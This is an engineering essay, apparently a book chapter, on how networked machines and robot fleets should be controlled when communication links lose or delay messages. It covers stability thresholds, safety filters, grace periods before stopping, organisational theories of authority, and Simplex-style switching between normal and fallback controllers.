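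When measurements are noisy and there are no acknowledgements, the best controller is in general not a simple multiple of the estimated state and has no explicit formula. *LQG Control Over Lossy TCP-like Networks With Probabilistic Packet Acknowledgements* (Garone, Sinopoli and Casavola, 2008) shows that losing only some of the acknowledgements also makes the best control law nonlinear. Still, Schenato and colleagues found that protocols with and without acknowledgements perform comparably when losses are moderate, so doing without them may be reasonable on a good link.

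Schenato and colleagues also compared two positions for the Pendubot's controller. A controller next to the motor clearly outperformed a remote one, even though the measurements then had to cross both lossy links. This was because its filter could compensate for missing measurements, and its commands did not have to cross the network. They conclude that engineers should put the controller as close to the motors as possible. Drones generally work this way, with an onboard computer that keeps the aircraft level while the pilot sends only a direction or a destination. A remote controller with a local backup is a weaker arrangement, partly because repeatedly switching between two controllers can itself make a machine unstable.

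If the controller has to be remote, the designer must also decide what the motor does when a command doesn't arrive. Schenato and colleagues simulated a machine with a = 1.2 that received only half of its commands. Applying no force worked better than repeating the previous command. This surprised them, but they caution that it is a single example.

### Losses that come together

All the arrival thresholds were derived for a link that loses each message independently, with a fixed probability. Schenato and colleagues call this an idealisation that keeps the mathematics tractable, and Sinopoli and colleagues leave correlated losses for later work.

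The network described earlier lost 1% of heartbeats on average, but half of the missed heartbeats were followed by another miss. If that network carries measurements from a machine with a = 1.5, each further loss after the first has a probability of 0.5 and multiplies the squared error by 2.25. The product of these two numbers, 1.125, is greater than 1, so the average squared error grows without limit. This happens even though 99% of the measurements arrive, far more than the 56% that the formula for independent losses requires. An operator therefore needs to measure how long the gaps last as well as how many messages arrive. Researchers have since derived conditions for links on which the chance of a loss depends on recent losses.

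Jamming is worse, because an attacker can choose when to block the link, such as when the machine is next to a person. Blocking it for two seconds every five minutes adds less than 1% to the average loss. But at ten messages a second, two seconds is 20 steps, and with a = 1.5 the error grows by a factor of about 3,300 in that time.

A shared outage also makes backup links less useful. Suppose a machine has two modems, each of which delivers 40% of messages. If they fail independently, at least one copy of a message arrives 64% of the time, which is enough for a = 1.5. If both depend on the same mast and always fail together, a message still arrives only 40% of the time, which is too low.

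### When a prohibition arrives late

Many overrides forbid an action instead of steering the agent, and Ramadge and Wonham's theory deals with these. It defines a rule as a set of permitted sequences of events. A rule is *controllable* if no uncontrollable event, meaning one the supervisor cannot prevent, can turn a permitted sequence into a forbidden one.

Suppose a technician can open the gate to a warehouse aisle with a badge. The centre cannot prevent this, but it can forbid robots to enter the aisle, and a local lock keeps the gate shut while a robot is inside. The rule that no robot may enter after the technician has used the badge is controllable, because only a robot's entry could break it, and the centre can forbid that entry. Without the lock, the technician could walk in on a robot already there, so the centre would have to keep robots out of the aisle altogether.

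This assumes that a prohibition takes effect at once. Feng Lin drops that assumption in *Control of Networked Discrete Event Systems* (2014). In his model, an agent follows its previous instructions until new ones arrive, and those may be up to M events out of date. Suppose M is 1 and the robot already has permission to enter when the technician uses the badge. The centre immediately sends a prohibition, but the robot enters before it arrives. During the delay, the centre cannot prevent the robot's entry, just as it cannot prevent the use of the badge.

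Lin's condition, *network controllability*, takes this into account. An event that can physically happen now must be acceptable if it is uncontrollable, or if the rule permitted it at any of the last M steps. With M = 0, this is the ordinary condition. *Overview of Networked Control with Imperfect Communication Channels* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) points out that a rule can fail Lin's test even if every event is controllable. The aisle rule is an example. Lost prohibitions have the same effect as late ones, provided the link never loses more than M in a row. If a rule passes both Lin's test and a similar one for what the centre can observe, a supervisor can enforce it exactly.

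The warehouse could protect the technician by forbidding the robot's entry earlier, for example when the technician passes an outer door. With M = 1, the robot might still enter after that, but its old permission would no longer apply once the gate opened. The warehouse could also keep the gate locked until the robot confirms that it will stay out.

Zhu and colleagues also describe a model in which controllable events are forbidden unless the supervisor enables them. Even with this seemingly safer default, each permission should carry an expiry time, because one that the centre sends just before the technician uses the badge may arrive just afterwards. Checking such a design also takes more computation as the delay grows. With ten uncontrollable events, the theoretical upper limit on this computation rises tenfold for each additional event of delay.

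Commands can also arrive in the wrong order. *Modeling and Analysis of Networked Discrete Event Systems with Multiple Control Channels* (2020) examines a supervisor that sends commands to each actuator over a separate channel with its own delays and losses. If the centre tells the robot to stay out and then tells the gate to open, the gate may receive its command first.

### Delays without a limit

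All of these tests require a known limit on the delay. When several supervisors must exchange information, *Distributed Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Timed Discrete-Event Systems* (2023) gives conditions for keeping the system safe and preventing it from getting stuck. These conditions also depend on a model of how the channels can behave.

Tripakis (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Discrete-Event Systems with Bounded or Unbounded Delay Communication*, considers two controllers that exchange messages. Delay is measured by the number of events that can happen between the sending of a message and its arrival, which is either at most k or unbounded. If the delay is unbounded, or if the controllers cannot communicate at all, it is undecidable whether suitable controllers exist, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every system. An engineer may still be able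 to prove that a particular design works. With bounded delay, a related problem about what the controllers can observe is decidable.

He also found that controllers that work on one network will work on a more predictable one, but this is not guaranteed if they must also avoid deadlock. A system tested only on the worst expected network may therefore deadlock on a better one.

Larsen and Zimmermann found a similar limit for commands that take effect only after a delay. If the number of pending commands is unlimited, no algorithm can always decide whether a controller can achieve its goal. If the number is limited, an algorithm can decide this, but its running time may grow extremely fast. An operator can impose such limits by rejecting old commands and capping how many can be pending. Rejecting old commands turns very late messages into lost ones, but during an outage every message is lost,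 so no fixed M is large enough.

### Safety filters on the agent

An agent that must handle fast hazards by itself needs an onboard check on its commands, including those from the centre. A *safety filter* lets a command through if it keeps the agent within a safe region, and otherwise replaces it, usually with the closest command that does. Many filters use a *control barrier function* b, which is zero or positive inside the safe region. In a common form, the filter requires

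rate of change of b ≥ −k·b,

where k is a positive constant. The agent can therefore approach the edge of the region only more and more slowly. Suppose b is the distance between a robot and a wall, k is 0.5 per second, and the robot can change its speed almost instantly. At 10 metres, it may approach at 5 metres per second, and at 2 metres only at 1 metre per second.

The robot can measure its distance from the wall without a link. But it may need a radio message to know the position of another robot behind a shelf. If that message is two seconds old and the other robot can travel at 2 metres per second, the other robot may be up to 4 metres closer than the message indicates.

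Agents can reduce this uncertainty by communicating before it becomes dangerous. In *Verifiably Safe Decentralized Control via Event-Triggered Topology Switching* (2026), an agent reconnects when its estimation error approaches the largest value for which the safety proof holds. In *Robust Multi-Agent Pursuit with Preemptive Communication via Reachability-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2026), an agent instead transmits when it predicts that its neighbours will lack the information they need to stay safe. Both methods avoid unnecessary messages, but they use the link when there is little room for error, so an agent still needs a fallback in case the link fails then.

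Two vehicles can also divide the available safety margin. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) gives each vehicle a share, with the shares adding up to one. Each vehicle's constraint is valid whatever the other does, so they don't need to exchange their planned commands. However, the filter rejects some safe combinations of commands in which one vehicle uses more than its share and the other uses less. The proof also requires both vehicles to calculate from the same broadcast positions. If a broadcast reaches only one of them, their shares may no longer add up to the available margin, and, as with the two generals, neither can be certain what the other has received.

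*Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) describes a more cautious filter that does not need to know what other agents will do. It allows an agent only those actions that satisfy the safety condition even if the others choose the worst possible ones. Sometimes no action passes this test, even though a central filter could find safe actions by coordinating all the agents.

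The filter in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026) tries alternatives to the original plan, starting with those that change it least. If none of those it examines is acceptable, it defaults to ordering the whole group of robots to wait, without checking that waiting is safe. A stationary robot could still be in the path of a moving one from another group. When communication is lost, the filter also has to predict where the other groups' robots are, so its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that prediction.

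If losses are random, a designer may only be able to guarantee safety with a certain probability. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (2025) calculates a lower bound on this probability for a system with delayed measurements and random losses in both directions. Proofs of this kind use a non-negative quantity that starts below η, is at least β in every unsafe state, and in a common version rises by no more than c per step on average. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most

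(η + cT)/β.

With invented values of η = 1, β = 1,000 and c = 0.01, the bound is about 1% after 1,000 steps and 10% after 10,000. At ten steps a second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes and 10,000 take about 17. A supplier who quotes such a probability should therefore also state the period and loss rates for which it holds. *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (2026) applies similar certificates to systems described by polynomial equations, again with both delay and loss.

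Some agents can do most of this work without a communication link. *Local Safety Filters for Networked Systems via Two-Time-Scale Design* (2026) develops filters that run locally with little communication, and evaluates them on frequency control in a power grid. Grid frequency suits this approach because equipment can measure it at its own connection to the grid, whereas a warehouse robot has no equivalent way to locate another robot behind a shelf.

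## Stop, wait or continue when contact is lost

A safety filter can keep a disconnected robot from driving into a wall, but it doesn't determine whether the robot should keep working. Because nobody can send the robot instructions once the link is down, the operator has to decide that in advance, by authorising the agent to do certain things for a certain time without supervision. This authority ranges from almost none, for an agent that stops as soon as it loses contact, to a great deal, for one that finishes its whole job.

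### Four options

Subject to the law, the operator can have the agent stop at once, continue within limits the centre approved beforehand, or return to a known place. The agent can also carry on as normal for a *grace period* before doing one of these three things.

| Option | What the agent must know on board | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | How to reach a safe state, and whether it may stand there | It blocks a junction or a fire door, perhaps because of a two-second dropout |
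| Continue within limits | Its position relative to the limits, the hazards around it, its remaining energy | Conditions have changed since the centre set the limits |
| Return to a known place | Its position, an open route, the energy needed for the trip | A new obstacle blocks the route, or many agents arrive together |
| Wait for a grace period | The time since the last valid message, and everything the later fallback needs | A hazard that only the centre knows about harms someone in the meantime |

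Choosing one option can rule out another. Suppose a drone loses contact 6 kilometres from its base with 15 minutes of battery left. At 12 metres per second, the flight home takes a little over 8 minutes in still air and 12.5 minutes against a wind of 4 metres per second. If the drone first waits for six minutes, it can get home on a calm day but not on a windy one. It therefore needs an estimate of the wind to know how long it can wait. It also needs a way to find its position, and a jammer that blocks the radio link may block satellite navigation too.

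An agent can prepare for an outage before one happens. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reactive planners, which switch to a fallback after detecting a change, from proactive ones, which keep several continuations open until it is clear which one is needed. In one example, a car approaches a junction where another vehicle may either yield or turn across its path. A proactive planner chooses an initial movement that still lets the car stop or proceed. The paper reports that designers mostly handle internal faults reactively.

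The proactive approach also suits radio links. Before entering a long tunnel with poor coverage, a car could move to the lane nearest the lay-bys and keep a speed at which it can still pull into one. A car that starts planning only after the link drops may be in the wrong lane. The disadvantage is that the proactive car drives more slowly even when the link holds.

Continuing within limits can also mean providing a simpler service. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes fallbacks that operators validate through drills and simulation before deployment. Traffic signals, for example, change to fixed timings with a pedestrian phase in every cycle, which is safer than dark signals. The proposal also lets a duty engineer pause an algorithm for up to four hours. An operator who adopts such a limit should check what happens if it expires during an outage,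 because the algorithm could restart while nobody can reach it.

### A simple model of the grace period

How long should an agent wait? Suppose that continuing without the centre causes a loss of c per hour, from harms that only a working link would have prevented, and that stopping causes a single loss S, however long the outage lasts. If the agent knew that the outage would last D hours, it would continue throughout when cD is less than S, and otherwise stop at once. The smallest possible loss is therefore the smaller of cD and S.

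The agent doesn't know D, but it can wait until the accumulated cost of continuing equals the cost of stopping. This happens after a time T at which

cT = S.

If the outage ends before T, the agent loses cD, and no other choice would have lost less. If the outage lasts longer, the agent loses cT by waiting and S by stopping, or 2S in total, when the best choice would have lost S. So its loss is never more than twice the smallest possible in hindsight. This is called the ski-rental argument, after a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last and rents skis until the total rent equals the price of a pair, then buys a pair.

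No other fixed waiting time gives as good a guarantee. An agent that stops earlier, at time t, does worst if the link returns just afterwards. Its total cost is then ct + S, which is more than double the ct it would have incurred by waiting, because ct is less than S. An agent that waits longer than T before stopping incurs more than S from waiting and then another S from stopping, which is more than double the cost of stopping at once.

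For illustration, let H be the harm of one accident, c = H/10,000 per hour and S = H/100,000. Operating without the centre then causes one extra accident per 10,000 hours, and one stop in 100,000 causes an accident. Neither rate comes from a real fleet. With these values, the waiting time is a tenth of an hour, or six minutes. The table gives the harm from each of three rules as a multiple of S.

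| Length of outage | Stop at once | Wait six minutes, then stop | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Just over 6 minutes | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 hours | 1 | 2 | 100 |

The waiting time, T, depends on where the agent is. If stopping on a motorway is ten times as dangerous as in this example, T becomes an hour. If the centre's help is ten times as valuable outside a school, T falls to 36 seconds. A single waiting time for a whole city is therefore probably wrong in most places, and an agent with a suitable map on board could vary it by location.

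An operator with good records of past outages can do better than the guarantee. Suppose 19 outages in 20 last ten seconds and the twentieth lasts two hours. An agent that waits six minutes before stopping then loses an average of 0.13S per outage, while one that stops just after ten seconds loses 0.08S, because any outage that has lasted that long will almost certainly continue. Waiting helps here because the agent learns from the length of the silence. If an outage were equally likely to end in the next minute however long it had already lasted, the agent would learn nothing by waiting and should either stop at once or never stop.

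A grace period also makes the technician wait longer before he can enter a silent robot's aisle. Six minutes is a long wait, so the operator might let some permissions expire sooner than others. The robot could lose permission to enter shared aisles after three seconds but keep working in a closed aisle for six minutes.

### When the whole fleet stops

The guarantee depends on S being the same whether one agent stops or a thousand do. Other drivers can steer around one stopped car, but when many stop together, as robotaxis did in San Francisco and Wuhan, they can block each other, the emergency services and the crews who come to move them.

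Suppose each additional stopped car raises the cost of every car's stop by 1% of S. If all 1,000 cars in a fleet stop, each stop costs about 11S. In an outage lasting just over six minutes, the six-minute rule then costs each car S for waiting and about 11S for stopping. Continuing, the best choice, would have cost only S, so the rule costs about twelve times as much.

Recalculating the waiting time with the higher cost gives 66 minutes. But if only one car has lost contact, because its own modem has failed, waiting that long costs 11S and then stopping costs S, again twelve times the best cost, which is S for stopping at once. A car that can't tell which situation it is in could wait about 20 minutes as a compromise, which limits the cost in either case to about 4.3 times the best.

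The car would do better if it knew which situation it was in. It might learn over a short-range radio that nearby cars have lost contact too, if the radio doesn't depend on the failed network. Agents could also stop at staggered times or leave the road at different places. All these measures need information or agreements that the operator has to arrange before the outage.

The danger of continuing can also rise for the whole fleet at once. If the centre loses contact just after discovering a dangerous software fault, c is too low for every car with that software. A storm can have the same effect by flooding roads and cutting the link. In such cases, a long grace period chosen to prevent a traffic jam leaves a thousand cars driving with no warning of the danger.

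### Can authority be central and local at once?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, calls a system *complex* if small failures can interact in ways nobody expected, and *tightly coupled* if its processes allow little delay or slack, so that a failure in one part quickly affects others. At Three Mile Island, four failures interacted, though the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse.

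Perrow argues that tightly coupled systems need central decisions, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation has a complete view. But complex systems need local decisions, because only people close to the equipment can understand an unexpected combination of small failures. According to the entry, it is "difficult, and perhaps impossible" for a system to be centralised and decentralised at the same time. Risky systems tended to be too centralised, although immediate central responses to failures had advantages.

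During an outage, the centre no longer has a complete view of its agents and cannot respond quickly, but the agents may still be tightly coupled. Two robots carrying a beam still have to stop together, and generators still have to keep supply and demand in balance. An operator can partly escape Perrow's dilemma by setting limits before the outage and letting the agents decide within them during it. But Perrow's theory is about accidents that nobody foresaw, and limits set in advance may not prevent those.

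Some researchers who studied organisations with unusually good safety records were more optimistic. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe flight operations on American aircraft carriers. The ships have a steep formal hierarchy, but events on deck can move too fast for anyone to consult it. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck therefore has the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations when necessary, without asking a superior. The navy does not punish a sailor whose decision to suspend them turns out to be wrong. More generally, Rochlin and his co-authors observe that authority on the ship may shift when something unexpected happens.

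Karl Weick, another researcher of this school, emphasised training. According to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), his idea is that members of an organisation learn to respond to a crisis in a uniform and appropriate way, so they can act locally while the chain of command remains in place. An operator can give every robot the same tested response more easily than the navy can train its sailors, but a robot is presumably worse at recognising when that response doesn't fit.

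The carriers are weaker evidence about outages than they first appear, because their crews communicated constantly. Rochlin and colleagues report that almost everyone involved in landing an aircraft communicated continuously over several channels. As many as a dozen people might monitor the settings of the gear that stops the aircraft. By April 1987, the carrier *Enterprise* had made 250,000 such landings, with about a million settings, and had no recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft. The crews achieved this good record with both local authority and constant communication, but an isolated agent lacks that communication.

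Dulac and colleagues also question whether carriers refute Perrow. The original researchers observed carriers in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert aircraft, so the system had slack. The low-ranking sailors could only *abort* a landing, under fairly simple conditions. A chapter in *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on the same school, points out that the original research studied units that did not necessarily represent their whole organisations.

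For agents, I would put most weight on the fact that the sailors could only abort, but in some cases aborting is itself dangerous.

The carrier studies support letting any agent stop on its own initiative where stopping is safe. They offer much less support for letting an agent decide to continue, which requires judging more complicated conditions. Dulac and colleagues warn that in tightly coupled systems, people who act alone can cause accidents when their decisions conflict with those made elsewhere. They cite the Zeebrugge ferry accident, in which the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, cargo, passengers and scheduling did not know how their decisions affected one another.

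They also consider Perrow too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he examines is redundancy. Designers can instead loosen the coupling. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake. A warehouse could similarly space its robots so that any one can stop, or continue to the end of its aisle, without affecting another.

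### Planning together for a period of silence

Without such spacing, agents need a joint plan for when they can't communicate. The centre can use as much computing power as it wants to prepare this plan in advance, but each agent must carry out its part using only its own observations.

Suppose two robots are pushing a box. At each step, each robot either pushes or waits, and then its sensor reports "clear" or "blocked". A robot's plan must specify an action for every sequence of reports it might receive. For three steps, there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 such sequences, so each robot has 2⁷ = 128 possible plans and the pair has 16,384. For five steps, each robot has about 2 billion plans and the pair has more than 4 billion billion. The centre can't choose the best plan for each robot separately, because pushing may help only if the other robot pushes too, and that depends on the reports the other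 robot has received.

In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) prove that finding the best of these plans is hard for the complexity class NEXP. This means that the worst-case computing time of any algorithm that always finds the best plan, even without searching through them all, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. This is true even with only two agents, and even if their combined observations would reveal the complete state of the world. A single controller with that complete information could find the best plan in polynomial time.

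The proof uses a puzzle about covering a grid with tiles when only certain tiles may be neighbours. Each of two agents learns one randomly chosen position on the grid and names a tile for it, without knowing the other's position. If the positions are the same or adjacent, the two tiles must be compatible. The agents can be sure of succeeding only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole grid, and the grid can be exponentially larger than the puzzle's description. A planner that could always find the best joint plan could therefore solve the puzzle, which computer scientists already knew to be this hard.

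Longer outages make planning much harder. Bernstein and colleagues describe an older method for agents that share their information every K steps. The number of states to consider grows doubly exponentially with K. If the number were 2^(2^K), for example, each additional step without communication would square it.

*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies cases where planning is easier. In one example, two robots try to meet on a grid without seeing each other. If neither robot's movements or observations affect the other's, planning can become much easier, and for some tasks with a definite goal an algorithm finds the best plan in polynomial time. The robots lose this independence if both can push the same obstacle. In the simplest case, where their rewards are separate too, the joint problem splits into one ordinary planning problem per robot.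 Reserving an aisle for each robot during an outage therefore reduces the coupling between robots and simplifies planning.

These results concern the best plan in the worst case, but an operator may accept a safe plan that wastes some time. A rule such as "finish the current aisle, then wait at its end" takes almost no computation. The operator still has to check that the robots can wait there safely and that no two will choose the same spot.

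### What the centre knows and what the agents know

The main argument for strong central control is that the centre has information no single agent has. It may learn from the fire service that a road is about to close, or notice that three cars in different districts have misread the same new road sign in one morning, even though each car's software reports that everything is normal. An agent with faulty perception also judges poorly whether it is fit to continue. These are reasons for short grace periods and narrow limits, particularly for new software or an unfamiliar area.

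The case for distributed control is that agents have current information about their surroundings and can act on it without a link. A centre can also make a mistake that affects every agent it supervises. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) argues that central monitoring is no longer enough for groups of AI agents built on language models, because supervising models may share the biases of the agents they watch and fail with them. It recommends varied sources of oversight, separate authority for different supervisors, and networks that detect and correct deviations through their own communication. Bisconti and colleagues have yet to test this conceptual argument in experiments.

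That remedy can help only when agents that lose the centre can still reach each other. Moving decisions from the centre to the agents also doesn't make those decisions independent, because a thousand cars with the same software will tend to make the same mistake.

A reasonable rule is that agents may stop on their own authority wherever stopping is safe, but only the centre may extend their time or area of operation. This works for a warehouse robot in a clear aisle. An aircraft needs authority to continue until it has landed, and a generator may need authority to keep running. Operators of aircraft and generators have to test this longer independent operation much more thoroughly before the link fails.

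## Switching between normal and emergency operation

Even a well-tested fallback is useless if the agent starts it too late, and it can do harm if the agent keeps switching in and out of it. Engineers therefore have to design the *mode switch*, the change between normal operation and fallback in either direction, as carefully as the two modes.

### The Simplex architecture

Much of this design work goes back to Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. According to Crenshaw's *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" describes a system that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. Engineers call this the *Simplex architecture*.

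In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. A simple check then shows whether the list is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one does the sorting, so the final list is always correct.

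A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can say whether it is the right one. Sha's solution is to check only whether the machine could still be rescued afterwards. At each step:

1. The capable controller, which may be a neural network or a person, proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. If a simple, verified controller could keep the machine safe from that state, the monitor lets the command through.
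4. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over immediately, while it can still recover the machine.

Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, and its secondary one uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides on Sha's article, Foo summarises its argument that spreading a development budget over several different versions of a program can make a system more or less reliable, and that having a simple, reliable core for critical functions matters more.

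Simplex belongs to a wider family of methods called *runtime assurance*, which check a controller's commands while the machine is operating. The safety filters described earlier belong to it too, but they adjust a command instead of handing control to another controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) begins with a case from May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor saw the danger from another aircraft and radioed him three times to recover. The radio worked, but nobody in the cockpit could act on the order. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

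### When the monitor must switch

The monitor must be able to identify the states that the simple controller can handle. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it satisfies all the safety constraints and operational limits. The *recoverable set* R consists of admissible states from which the simple controller can take over and keep the machine within R. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. Its state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time.

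A robot that approaches a hazard at speed v and can brake at rate a is in a recoverable state if its distance d from the hazard is at least v²/2a. At 2 metres per second, with braking of 2 metres per second squared, the minimum distance is 1 metre.

The monitor cannot wait until the robot reaches this limit, because detection and switching take time. A common method, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture*, is to shrink R by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how long one time step lasts. The same reasoning applies to the loss of a link, but the time is longer. Let

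Δ = t_silence + t_check + t_switch,

where t_silence is how long the agent waits before it declares the link lost, t_check is the interval between the monitor's checks, and t_switch is the time the fallback needs to take control of the motors. The agent may continue in normal operation only if every state it could reach within Δ is in R. For the robot at constant speed, this means

d ≥ vΔ + v²/2a.

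If checking and switching take a tenth of a second each, the robot needs 1.4 metres for a hazard that its own sensors can detect. If only the centre can detect the hazard, and the robot declares the link lost after two seconds of silence, it needs 5.4 metres. The agent has to pass this test while the link appears to be working, because the link may already have failed.

### Switching too late, or unnecessarily

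*Late detection* puts the machine outside R before the fallback starts. Suppose a robot approaches a blind corner at 2 metres per second because a ceiling camera shows the centre that the other side is clear. If the link fails when the robot is 3 metres away, it will pass the corner before the two seconds of silence are over. Zheng and colleagues point out that a reactive planner cannot prevent a failure that is already unavoidable when it detects the change. A change in conditions can also make a state unsafe before the vehicle moves.

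The remedy is to decide earlier. The robot could slow down before the corner until it can rely on its own camera, or the centre could keep everyone else out of the area until the robot reports that it has passed. The fallback must also work fast enough. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) criticises existing methods for designing backup controllers because they set no real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous course. Without a deadline, a drone may return to its route only when its battery is nearly empty.

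Earlier switching causes more *false triggers*, in which the agent abandons normal operation although nothing is wrong. False triggers can remove the protection altogether if they lead users to turn the system off. One pilot in a study of Auto GCAS thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do this. The system's developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, and concluded that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to recover.

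A more accurate estimate of R reduces false triggers without reducing safety. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, demonstrate this with a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. The states from which a backup controller can recover the robot depend on how sharply the path curves. They calculate a separate set of these states in advance for each range of curvature, rather than using only the states that are recoverable on every possible curve. The monitor then combines the sets for the stretch ahead. It can also choose among several backup controllers, and lets the capable controller continue if any of them could recover the robot. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

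But this precision depends on the model. Predicting one step ahead was enough in a simulation that used the same equations as the safety calculation. Jäger and colleagues needed a more realistic simulation to find out how far ahead the monitor had to predict when the robot did not follow those equations exactly.

### Why a flickering link can destabilise a machine

When a link is intermittent, an agent may switch to its fallback mode, receive one message, resume normal operation, and lose contact again a second later. A car that does this in traffic will repeatedly brake and pull away. Rapid switching can be worse in a machine that needs constant correction, because alternating between two controllers can make the machine unstable even if each controller is stable on its own.

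Consider an invented vehicle with a sideways error p and a heading error q, measured in suitable units. The errors change at these rates per second:

| Mode | Rate of change of p | Rate of change of q |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −0.5p + 0.31q | −7.85p − 0.5q |
| Fallback | −0.5p + 7.85q | −0.31p − 0.5q |

Suppose a vehicle has a sideways error of 1 and no heading error. After one second of normal operation, the sideways error is gone, but the heading error has a size of about 3. If the vehicle then switches to its fallback controller, the heading error becomes a sideways error of about 9 after another second. If it keeps switching every second, the error after ten seconds is about 70,000 times its original size. Either controller alone would have reduced the error to less than 4% of its original size in that time. The error grows because each controller temporarily turns a small error of one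 kind into a large error of the other, and the vehicle switches before the controller has removed the large error.

To prevent this, the vehicle can stay in each mode for a minimum time, called the *dwell time*. Suppose that in both modes the total error satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ M e^(−kt) |x(0)|,

where M allows for temporary growth and k is the rate of long-term decay. After a stay of length T, the error is at most M e^(−kT) times what it was at the start. This factor is less than 1 if

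T > ln(M)/k.

If every dwell time exceeds this bound by some fixed amount, the error shrinks from one switch to the next and eventually disappears. The vehicle in the table has M = 5 and k = 0.5 per second, so any dwell time above 3.2 seconds is enough. A shorter one might also work, since the bound assumes that every switch comes at a bad moment.

Some stays can be shorter if the average is long enough. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (1999), limit the number of switches in any period of length t to

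N₀ + t/τ,

where τ is the average dwell time and N₀ allows for an occasional burst. They prove that for a broad class of linear systems, a large enough τ guarantees stability whatever the value of N₀. For the bound above, N switches multiply the error by at most M^(N+1) e^(−kt), so it is again sufficient that τ is greater than ln(M)/k. But with M = 5, a burst of four switches allows a temporary growth of up to 5⁵, or 3,125 times. The error would eventually die out, but the vehicle might have left the road by then.

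A designer cannot apply the dwell time equally in both directions, because an agent that has just resumed normal operation must switch back immediately if the monitor detects danger. Hespanha and Morse warn that in nonlinear systems, keeping a controller in charge for a fixed minimum time can let the error become infinite within a finite time. The agent should therefore apply the dwell time only in the fallback. Staying there for more than 2 ln(M)/k (6.4 seconds for this vehicle) makes the error shrink over each full cycle, even if each period of normal operation is extremely short.

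If the centre decides when to switch, its decisions can arrive late as well. Vu and Morgansen, in *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, give a condition for stability that combines a minimum average dwell time with upper limits on the delays.

Besides waiting, a system can prevent rapid alternation through *hysteresis*, which makes the conditions for returning to normal operation stricter than those for staying in it. Jäger and colleagues' robot leaves normal operation when no backup controller could recover it from the predicted state. It returns only when its error is well inside a smaller region where they have proved that the backup controller is stable. Similarly, a system could declare a communication link lost after three missed heartbeats but restored only after, say, 20 successful ones.

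### A telescope that recovers after one success

Tong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JW-ASTClaw*, describe a system with no such protection. A language model chooses observations for a solar telescope at Ganyu in China, and the design has four levels:

- At level 0, a model on a remote server makes the decisions.
- At level 1, the programs that analyse clouds, image quality and solar flares only summarise their data, and a model at the station is meant to decide.
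- At level 2, the telescope's older rule-based scheduler takes over.
- At level 3, people operate the telescope.

A monitor repeatedly checks whether the remote model responds. After three failures in a row, each with a five-second timeout, the system moves to level 1 in less than a minute. A single successful call restores level 0.

If the link repeatedly fails two checks and then passes one, the system never leaves level 0, although two thirds of its calls fail. If the link repeatedly fails three checks and then passes one, the system changes level twice in every four checks.

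Random failures also make the system change level often. If checks run every ten seconds and each has an independent 50% chance of failing, three failures in a row take an average of 14 checks to occur, while one success takes an average of two. The system therefore changes level about 45 times an hour and spends seven eighths of its time relying on a link that fails half the time. If the system required five successes in a row before returning, it would change level about nine times an hour and spend most of its time at level 1.

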